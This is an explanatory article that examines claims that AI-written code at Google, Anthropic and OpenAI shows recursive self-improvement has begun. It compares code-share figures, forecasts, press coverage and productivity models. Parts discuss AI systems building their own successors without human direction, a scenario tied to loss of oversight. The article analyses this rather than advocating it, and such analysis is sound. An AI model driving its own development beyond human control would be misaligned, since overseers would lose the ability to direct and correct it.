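# The claim that AI-written code at AI labs shows recursive self-improvement has begun

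## What the companies said about AI-written code, and what they counted

Since late 2024, leaders and engineers at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have reported that AI writes a growing share of their code, from a quarter at first to most of it later and, by some accounts, nearly all. Because these companies use code to build and train their next AI systems, some people inside and outside them believe recursive self-improvement has begun.

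Recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI, with each improved system helping to make the next. The idea goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". In its broad sense, the term now covers any case in which AI helps build its successors, even if people stay in charge throughout. In its strict sense, it means that AI designs and builds its own successor without people directing the steps.

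Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the strict sense of recursive self-improvement in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. The company describes a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and adds that "we are not there yet". Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, used the broad sense in a podcast interview in October 2026. According to 龙 in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, he described the present as a stage in which AI agents and human researchers advance the work together, with the autonomous end state still far off. Almost any amount of AI-written code meets the broad definition if it is used to build AI, but even 100 percent would not meet the strict one if people still chose what to build and judged the results.

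### The statements

The best-known early figure comes from Alphabet's earnings call of October 2024, when Pichai (2024) told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of new code at Google, which was then "reviewed and accepted by engineers". The figure didn't cover the large stock of code that people had already written there over two decades. The next day, the headline of McKenna (2024), *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, left out the word "new", though the article kept it. By mid-2025 the figure was 30 percent, according to 9to5Google, again for code that people reviewed before accepting it.

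In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would soon be writing 90 percent of code. A separate discussion below covers how that prediction turned out.

The highest figures date from January 2026. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code by itself over many steps), wrote on X that he had not edited code by hand for over two months. He put the share of AI-written code for the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%". But an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the share was 70 to 90 percent company-wide and about 90 percent for Claude Code's own code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon also said "100%", but he was answering for himself and not for OpenAI.

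Google's figures kept rising. On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that coding agents wrote about 50 percent of the company's code and that engineers then reviewed it, Computer Weekly reported. In April 2026, Pichai said that AI generated 75 percent of new code and that engineers approved it, according to *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026). Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the earlier figures as 25 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in the fall of 2025. Pichai also called the workflow "truly agentic", meaning that engineers now supervise teams of agents instead of prompting a model for completions.

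Anthropic's June 2026 essay gave the most carefully specified of these figures. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the company's merged code, meaning code accepted into its shared codebase. Before Claude Code came out as a research preview in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

| Date | Speaker | Share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Pichai, Google | over 25% | new code, reviewed by engineers | Pichai |
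| January 2026 | Cherny, Anthropic | "pretty much 100%" | the company's code, not further specified | Nolan |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70–90% | the company's code, not further specified | Nolan |
| Early 2026 | Ashkenazi, Alphabet | about 50% | code from "coding agents", reviewed by engineers | Computer Weekly |
| April 2026 | Pichai, Google | 75% | new code, approved by engineers | Kanchwala |
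| May 2026 | Anthropic | over 80% | lines merged to production | Anthropic |

The 75 percent is Google's newest figure, and Pichai seems to have lost interest in producing another. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, gives no code share in his prepared remarks for July 2026. He instead describes a Chrome browser team that expected to finish a two-year job in three months. When the host of the October podcast asked him to update the old 25 percent, he said the number had become "like meaningless" because AI now influences every piece of code that Google touches. Dominguez (2026) quotes the exchange in *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours*. Pichai said Google now tracks other measures, including rollbacks, which are changes that engineers later have to undo. These had fallen by a third in the four weeks after the launch of its Gemini 4 Argon model. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que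 medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reported the same dismissal on October 22.

### What the percentages are percentages of

Google's researchers have published a definition, and it is narrower than most readers of the headlines would guess. In June 2024 Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, described a tool that suggests how to continue the code at the cursor, much as a phone suggests the next word. They counted the characters that engineers accepted from these suggestions, and divided by that number plus the characters that engineers typed by hand:

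AI share = accepted characters ÷ (accepted characters + typed characters)

By this measure AI accounted for 50 percent in June 2024. Four months later Pichai said "more than a quarter". The two figures almost certainly measure different things, since Google's engineers presumably did not halve their use of AI in that time.

A likely cause is pasted text, which the 2024 formula leaves out. Programmers copy and paste a great deal, and *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this affects the AI share. The paper's main measure includes pastes of under 1,000 characters in the denominator and excludes pastes of whole files. For the same engineers using the same tool over four weeks in March 2025, the AI share was 28.7 percent with pastes counted and 70.6 percent without them. These percentages imply that out of every 100 characters,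 the tool supplied about 29, and engineers typed about 12 and pasted about 59.

Pichai may have been using the measure with pastes counted, since 28.7 percent falls between his "more than a quarter" of October 2024 and the 30 percent of mid-2025, but Tabachnyk and colleagues do not connect their measure to his figure. The formula also fits the later numbers poorly, because it counts what happens in an editor while a person types and accepts suggestions, and an agent can write a whole change without anyone typing. If Google switched to another count as agents took over, the rise from 25 to 75 percent combines a real change in how people work with a change in measurement, and it is unclear how much each contributed.

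Anthropic counts lines at a later stage than Google, when they are merged into the production codebase. Google's count can include accepted suggestions that engineers delete minutes later. Anthropic's count also leaves out the many scripts that engineers and agents run once and throw away, as well as experimental code that never enters the main codebase. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that its figure is "over 80%", while its leaders have publicly estimated "90% or more", because the leaders were including this code.

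The two numbers can both be true. For example, if a company merged 100 lines of code, 80 of them written by AI, and its agents wrote another 100 lines of throwaway scripts, AI would have written 80 percent of the merged code and 90 percent of all the code.

In the same footnote, Anthropic gives two reasons for thinking that 80 percent understates Claude's part. Its system for tracing lines to Claude misses some, and the lines it does not trace include files that ordinary software generates automatically. The hand-written share of merged code is therefore below 20 percent, but Anthropic does not say by how much.

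The AI-written share of code can also rise without people writing any less. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a fifth of that code did not come from Claude, that fifth would equal 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. The hand-written amount is surely lower, because the tracing has gaps and some files are generated automatically. Still, much of the rise in Claude's share from low single digits to 80 percent could come from code that Claude added to what people were already producing.

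The figures in the table do not form a single trend, because they were not all measured the same way. Pichai's 75 percent is a share of "new code" by a method he did not explain, while Anthropic's 80 percent is a share of merged lines, so nobody can tell from them which company relies on AI more. Cherny's figure and the spokesperson's differ by up to 30 points for the same company in the same month. The most useful comparison is between Anthropic's earlier and later figures, which the company presents as one measure. The rise between them is far too large for gaps in the tracing to explain.

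### Amodei's forecast

Amodei made his prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, while answering a question about jobs. According to CFR's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said of AI writing 90 percent of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He was more cautious about the twelve-month mark, saying "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He did not say whose code he meant. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, including the overall design.

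Retellings altered nearly every part of Amodei's prediction. The Information, a technology news site, reported that he predicted AI would write 90 percent of "all code". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, changed the deadline to six to nine months and softened the number to "up to 90%". The most serious distortion was the loss of his "may". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, noted that people often quote Amodei as expecting AI to write essentially all code within a year, when he had only called it possible.

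The six months ended in September 2025, and Amodei said that things had gone roughly as he predicted. He had forecast 90%, and that month he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams", though "not uniformly".

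Greenblatt collected these statements that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and concluded that the prediction had failed even if "the code" was charitably read as Anthropic's own. He believed that AI wrote around 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50 percent across the company. He thought the company-wide share was probably closer to 90 than to 50 percent if it included every script that was of any use. He also doubted that even a true 90 percent would mean a large gain in productivity. He had no internal data and relied on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees. But 50 percent in October 2025 falls between the low single digits of early that year and the 70 to 90 percent that the spokesperson gave in January, and nothing in Anthropic's later figures suggests that he was far off.

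Greenblatt guessed that reaching 90 percent would take nine to fifteen months from the date of the forecast, or between December 2025 and June 2026. In May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic reported "more than 80%" of merged code. On that count, Amodei missed his deadline by at least eight months. On the looser count, which includes scripts and experiments, he was probably late by a little or not at all. His remark about "essentially all" is harder to score. Anthropic had not reached that level for merged code by March 2026, but he had only said "may", so the shortfall does not refute him, and success would not have earned him much credit. Overall, he was badly wrong about the date but much less wrong about the direction, at least for his own company.

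Amodei's forecast failed by a wide margin for the software industry as a whole. The Information said in September 2025 that it had not come true, but part of its evidence was an estimate from Claude, which put AI's share of code in production at 20 to 25 percent and gave Amodei an F. Better evidence supports the same conclusion. Nolan cites a study in *Science* which found that AI wrote about 29 percent of the Python functions that US users put on the code-hosting site GitHub. She also cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who put his company's share at about 30 percent in April 2025. In January 2026 Kahn judged the forecast "largely true" of Anthropic but put most other businesses at 20 to 40 percent.

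Surveys give higher numbers, partly because they use broader definitions and sample people who already use AI. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares two of them. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, asked technology professionals what share of the code they contributed in 2025 was "generated or significantly assisted" by AI, and the 979 answers averaged 42 percent. All the respondents had used AI at work in the past year. In a survey for the software company New Relic, released in June 2026, 67 percent of 200 US managers put AI's share of their organization's weekly code output between 51 and 75 percent. That count included code AI had "significantly refactored" (reorganized), and the managers came from larger companies that already used AI for software work. EconoTimes points out that averaging such numbers would not give an industry figure, and nobody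 seems to have a sound one. Sonar's respondents also did not expect to reach 90 percent soon, with average forecasts of 55 percent for 2026 and 65 percent for 2027.

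## The case that self-improvement has begun, and the case that this is ordinary tooling

The share of a lab's code written by AI is relevant to self-improvement only if that code helps build the next model. People who think self-improvement has begun say that Claude writes code that Anthropic uses to train the next Claude, which then writes more and better code for the one after it. They think this loop is already running, even though people still choose the goals and check the results.

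Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has made the claim most directly. He told TIME magazine that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is "a present phenomenon", according to Transformer's March 2026 newsletter article *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. The same TIME story reported that Claude wrote 70 to 90 percent of "the code used in developing future models". In January, Anthropic's spokesperson had given Fortune the same range for all of the company's code. Anthropic may have given TIME a separate figure for model development, or the description may have changed in the retelling. The difference matters because only code used to build AI can contribute to recursive self-improvement. Google's 75 percent is weak evidence for the same reason, since much of its code has nothing to do with training models.

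Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar claim in June 2025, when the code shares were much lower. He wrote that scientists were reporting being two or three times as productive as before, and called the situation "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also granted that it wasn't the same as an AI system updating its own code autonomously (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* presented a new coding model as the company's first "that was instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's staff used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and interpret its test results. Researchers had Codex, the company's coding agent, monitor the training run for patterns and propose fixes. Engineers used it to find bugs and to adapt the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. When one researcher wanted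 to know whether the new model got more done per turn, the model wrote simple text-matching rules, ran them over all the session logs and produced a report. This is real work on a model's development, but the model doesn't decide what to build in any of the examples. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines that said "Codex built itself" an overstatement, and noted that other software firms were using AI for similar jobs.

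OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, states that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement". The company's rules call for extra safeguards at the High level. A month later, Transformer reported that OpenAI's best model could solve only 8 percent of the tasks in a benchmark built from research and engineering bottlenecks inside the company. The system card is compatible with the launch post, because a model can help a great deal with its own development and still be unable to do most of it.

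OpenAI made the claim again on June 2, 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a policy proposal addressed to the US government. The proposal reports "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems" and explains the term as AI development "itself accelerated by AI". This is the broad sense of the term, but a high share of AI-written code isn't enough to meet it, because development also has to speed up. The proposal gives no measurement of the speed-up. It also concedes that policymakers "currently lack reliable ways to measure progress" toward self-improvement, and calls for a federal institute to develop them.

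Elon Musk went further in March 2026. "Every successive model is built by the one before it," he said of the Grok models made by his company xAI, with people "gradually getting less and less in the loop". Associated Press' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Musk also said the process was not yet fully automated, but he thought it might be by the end of 2026 and would be no later than 2027. "Built by" suggests self-improvement in the strict sense, but his qualification that the process is not yet fully automated makes this a claim in the broad sense. The quoted remarks do not identify any task that Grok performs.

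### How the press told it

Anthropic's June essay, by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, included both the share of code written by AI and a warning about self-improvement. They wrote "We are not there yet" and added that full self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

CNN's headline, *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself* (2026), changed "could" to "will", although the story's summary used "may". Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) kept "could", and the article made clear that Anthropic did not think the threshold had been crossed. But its full headline also said the company was urging "a global pause on development". Anthropic had written that it would be good to have the option of a pause, and that it expected to join one if other leading developers verifiably did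 the same.

Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), by contrast, understated AI's current role. AI already helps build its successors, and most of Anthropic's essay is evidence of that. The essay used "could" for the possibility of AI building them alone. Tom's Hardware mentioned only the share of code written by AI in its headline, and weeks later Der Spiegel (2026) still told readers that self-improving systems did not yet exist.

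None of these headlines announced that self-improvement had begun. Those that exaggerated made it sound nearer or more certain than Anthropic had. The claim that it has already begun comes mainly from the companies, and journalists who repeated it tended to blur the two senses. In late April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cited Boris Cherny's "pretty much 100%" as a warning sign and, in the same passage, described OpenAI's plan for a fully autonomous AI researcher by 2028. In May, Anthropic's in-house institute reported signs of AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research. Axios' next *Behind the Curtain* (2026) column on the subject described this as AI "building itself".

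Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) used both senses of self-improvement within a few lines. It said that self-improvement "may already be underway", since developers have used AI in AI design for years, and then that "true self-improving systems" were close but had not arrived.

### The compiler comparison

Sceptics accept that AI writes the code but doubt that this is fundamentally new, because programmers have always used software to build better software. The best example is the compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Before compilers, people wrote those instructions themselves. Today compilers produce nearly all of them, so in one sense machines have written almost all the world's code for decades. Programmers even use compilers to build the compiler's next version, and nobody took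 this for the start of an intelligence explosion. Autocomplete took over more of the typing. Sceptics think coding agents take over even more of it, while a person still decides what the program is for.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, applies the same reasoning to AI. He told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next, and he described the models' role as a supporting one. Some researchers have tried to give models a larger role. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a project that lets an AI agent rewrite the code that trains a small language model on a single chip. Thickstun said efforts of this kind had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

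In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, says the evidence in Anthropic's essay shows a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". He expects progress to continue and doesn't rule out that it will speed up.

The comparison with compilers has a weak point, because using a compiler to build itself speeds it up only once. Suppose programmers write a compiler that produces faster code than the old one. They compile its source code with the old compiler and get a working but slow copy of the new one. They compile the same source with that copy and get a fast one. If they do it a third time, they get the same program again. GCC's developers test their widely used free compiler this way, building it three times and checking that the last two copies match. Any further gain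 has to come from a person with a new idea, because the faster compiler is no better at improving compilers.

AI models are getting better at work that goes into making AI models. Anthropic gives each new model the same assignment, to make code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the original code is and shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models still holds because the assignment is the same, and no compiler has a comparable record of improvement.

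This shows that AI coding differs from earlier tools, but it doesn't establish the whole loop. The loop requires that better models do better AI research and that this research helps produce better models. Anthropic's test covers only the first requirement. It would give the same result whether earlier Claudes contributed much to Claude's rise from 3 to 52 or nearly all of the rise came from more compute and the ideas of Anthropic's researchers.

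### A loop with people in it

Sceptics also argue that a loop which needs people at every step may never lead to runaway improvement. Some of the support for this comes from Anthropic, which writes that in engineering "humans supply the goal", even if they no longer need to supply the method, and that Claude remains much weaker than people at choosing goals.

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows why this could matter so much. The law holds that the part of a process that doesn't get faster limits the speed of the whole. If *h* is the fraction of the original time that people's work takes up, and AI does everything else *s* times faster, then

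overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

Suppose people's work takes a tenth of the total time in a process, and AI does the rest. If AI does its part 10 times faster, the whole process becomes 5.3 times faster. If AI does its part 100 times faster, the whole process becomes 9.2 times faster, and the overall speedup can never reach 10, however good the AI becomes. Anthropic reports that it has already run into this limit, because engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

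Anthropic replies in the essay that the human part of the work is small and shrinking. It argues that ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Choosing the direction is a "single-digit fraction" of the work, so each researcher can steer far more of it than before, even if Claude never acquires good research taste. Models might also learn taste eventually, as they have learned other skills they once lacked.

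This is a fair answer to the objection that people's involvement makes this ordinary tooling. Work that ran ten times faster would fit a decade of research into a year, the sort of gain Altman hoped for in 2025. But the speed-up levels off if people keep doing a fixed share of the work, so this isn't a runaway process. For the speed-up to keep growing, each new model would have to take over some of what people still do. Anthropic expects the human role to keep narrowing, but of the futures it describes, it considers likely the one in which people still set research directions and judge results.

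### Who gains from the impression

The companies that report these figures also sell the tools that produce them. OpenAI's statement that a model helped create itself comes from a product launch page that also lists which paid plans include the model. Cherny's "100%" advertises the coding product he runs. Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, published its June essay days after it filed confidentially to go public, and Nolan reports that the timing made some observers suspect hype. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train", as Scientific American reported.

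Some critics also see a political motive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of using talk of safety to obtain regulation that would slow its rivals. Anthropic denies this. OpenAI's proposal asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Smaller companies have taken up self-improvement too. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the Japanese company Sakana AI opened a lab for self-improving AI. It also quotes the analyst Michael Spencer, who observed that the latest very large seed rounds had gone to start-ups in this area.

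All this is good reason to give little weight to a bare percentage or a phrase like "creating itself". It is a weaker reason to doubt claims that come with a method and caveats, and the companies published some things that went against their commercial interest. For example, Anthropic wrote in its June essay that its figure for code per engineer was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain.

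OpenAI's safety document is harder to judge. A High rating brings obligations, so the company had a motive to play down in that document what it played up in the launch post. Yet it also rated the model High for cybersecurity there as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model had reached that level. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, is probably about right that Anthropic's essay contains "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

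### Where the two sides actually disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what "self-improvement" means. Hubinger says self-improvement in the broadest sense is here. Thickstun, who wants to calm people down, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for a while. The two men hardly differ on the facts they describe. The AI companies don't share a definition either. The programmer Simon Willison noticed how often OpenAI was using the abbreviation RSI in September 2026, and thought it was the company's "new AGI", a reference to artificial general intelligence, another goal that people define in many ways (Willison, 2026).

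Almost everyone quoted here agrees that self-improvement in the strict sense has not begun, but they differ over when it might. Axios reported that Clark puts the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave full automation of AI research a 10 percent chance by the end of 2026. Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA, expects "a longer journey than Anthropic expects". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks the companies are getting close and calls the attempt probably the worst idea in human history.

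Under any definition of recursive self-improvement, it remains unclear whether more AI-written code means more research, and whether more research makes AI improve faster. A laboratory can double its code and learn nothing more if the new code only tidies up existing code, or if a lack of code was never holding its researchers back. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, doubts that self-improvement can get past "data and compute bottlenecks". If he is right, a company could have many more good ideas and still wait just as long for the chips to test them on.

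## Whether more AI-written code means more research gets done

The share of a team's code that AI writes isn't enough to work out how much more the team gets done. If a team writes 1,000 lines by hand and adds 9,000 from AI, its AI share is 90 percent. But if each added line is worth a hundredth of a hand-written one, the team gets only 9 percent more done. Another team might need 1,000 lines, as before, and have AI write 900 of them. Its AI share is also 90 percent, but its gain is whatever people do with the time they save.

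Greenblatt made a similar point for Redwood Research in October 2025. He guessed that even if AI really wrote 90 percent of Anthropic's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to write that people produce a lot of it. He expected an even smaller gain if staff were using Claude as much as possible just to practise or to test their own product. One reader replied that this could be true only if the quality of merged code had fallen a lot, and that a gain of less than four times would have been surprising. But code can pass review and work perfectly while adding little of value.

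*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests (sets of proposed code changes accepted into the shared codebase) within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the firm labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written, and the average developer's monthly number had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

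Some of that rise may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after taking up AI, using developers whose AI use had not changed to estimate the general trend. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. These figures are all roughly in line with Greenblatt's guess. The firm put no limit on AI use, so He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

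Developers don't seem to have inflated their output with small or routine changes. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance. But He and colleagues couldn't measure what the added code accomplished.

### Bottlenecks and the eightfold rise in code

The extra code at that firm piled up at review. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers covered what people no longer reviewed, and the share of changes that engineers had to undo did not rise.

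Research has more steps that coding agents don't speed up, such as choosing experiments and making sense of the results. Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 8 times faster:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8

Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would only be twice as fast.

Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that this calculation can't describe what is happening at Anthropic, because it assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Under that assumption, a researcher who completes 1.8 times as many projects would also write 1.8 times as much code, and could never write more than twice as much. Anthropic reported 8 times as much merged code per engineer. Either its researchers put more code into each project because the extra code is useful, or much of the added code is worth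 little. Kwa works out what follows if the new lines are as good as the old ones and researchers divide their time sensibly.

His simplest model is the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs two inputs:

research output = code^b × other work^(1 − b)

Here *b* is the share of time that went into coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and assumes that AI helps only with coding. If the amount of code increases 8-fold, the researcher's uplift, which is how many times more they get done with AI than without it, is 8^0.5, or 2.83. In this model, more code always increases research output, but each additional line adds less.

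Kwa then allows for different degrees of bottleneck with a more general formula:

research output = [b × code^r + (1 − b) × other work^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace the other. At 0, more code is useless without more of the other work, and the reverse is also true. At 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and at higher values extra code can largely replace other work. For each value of σ, Kwa calculated how much faster coding must have become to produce 8 times the code.

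| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time then spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes from row to row. When σ is low, researchers have little use for extra code, so they would write 8 times as much only if coding had become extremely fast. That would also free most of their day for other work. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to produce the same rise in code. At an 8-fold rise, the differences in coding speed and time spent coding offset each other almost exactly, which Kwa calls a mathematical coincidence. He rules out values of σ below 0.5 because he doubts that coding is more than 23 times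 faster or that Anthropic's staff spend less than 17 percent of their time coding.

He also tried a model in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. That lowered the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. His overall estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, and he thinks the true figure is probably above 2.

### Whether the added lines are worth as much

Kwa says that the new lines may not be as good as the old ones. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In an early-2025 METR trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the factor at Anthropic is 1.83, a central estimate that Kwa calls "sketchy", the 8-fold rise falls to 4.4-fold and his last model gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1.

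Researchers may also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa saw colleagues at METR redo a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check, and build a diagram of how a project's tasks depended on each other. People might also spend more time on code because AI has made it fun.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought Kwa was relying too heavily on one number. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave around 2.7 times as much real code, and the Cobb-Douglas formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6.

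Kwa's best reply is that wordiness can't explain most of the recent rise in Anthropic's code per person. It was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times that level over the next two quarters, even though the newer models aren't much wordier. This reply doesn't address low-value code, which people have more reason to write as it gets easier to produce.

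There is good evidence from outside the AI labs that lines of code can increase greatly while finished work barely increases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less widespread, and compared what happened next. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 percent. The increase reached 140 percent with the addition of agents that work alongside the developer, and 180 percent with the further addition of agents that work alone.

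The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions that people can install. More new apps also appeared in app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. A release may contain more than it used to, so the 30 percent could understate the gain, but it is still far below the 17-fold increase in lines of code.

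Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which is half of Kwa's minimum. With that elasticity, Kwa's formula would imply that coding at Anthropic had become about 270 times faster and took up less than 2 percent of people's time, which nobody believes. The two elasticities don't measure quite the same thing, and AI research differs from app development. But if strong bottlenecks are normal in software, the likelier explanation for much of the 8-fold rise is that the added code is worth less. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is possible, but his own correction for wordiness lowers it to about 2, and any further allowance for low-value code would lower it more.

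Anthropic could help narrow down which elasticity in Kwa's table is right by publishing how its researchers spend their time, since each elasticity implies a different share of time spent coding. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track how researchers spend their time, and warns that benchmark scores, the main evidence so far, may not translate into real productivity gains.

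### What staff report and what trials find

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was "somewhat lower", partly because developers have misjudged such gains before. In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff reported using Claude in 60 percent of their work and a productivity gain of 50 percent.

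The best-known case is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). In an August 2025 post on how it communicates its findings, METR (2025) considered the lesson that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" more reliable than the slowdown itself.

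METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, and did not find a slowdown this time. Tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4 percent less for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because many of the keenest AI users refused to take part if they might have to work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models give "material acceleration" and that this kind of trial no longer measures it reliably.

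METR turned to surveys instead, and tried to separate speed from value, because AI can quickly build things, such as an interactive dashboard, that hardly matter to the project. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers and software engineers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but three differently worded questions about the value of the work gave medians of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even these may be too high. Seven people claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions, and METR was confident that the two whose public output it could check were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

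The difference between speed and value also applies to Anthropic's own examples. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they were useful but didn't save four years of someone's time.

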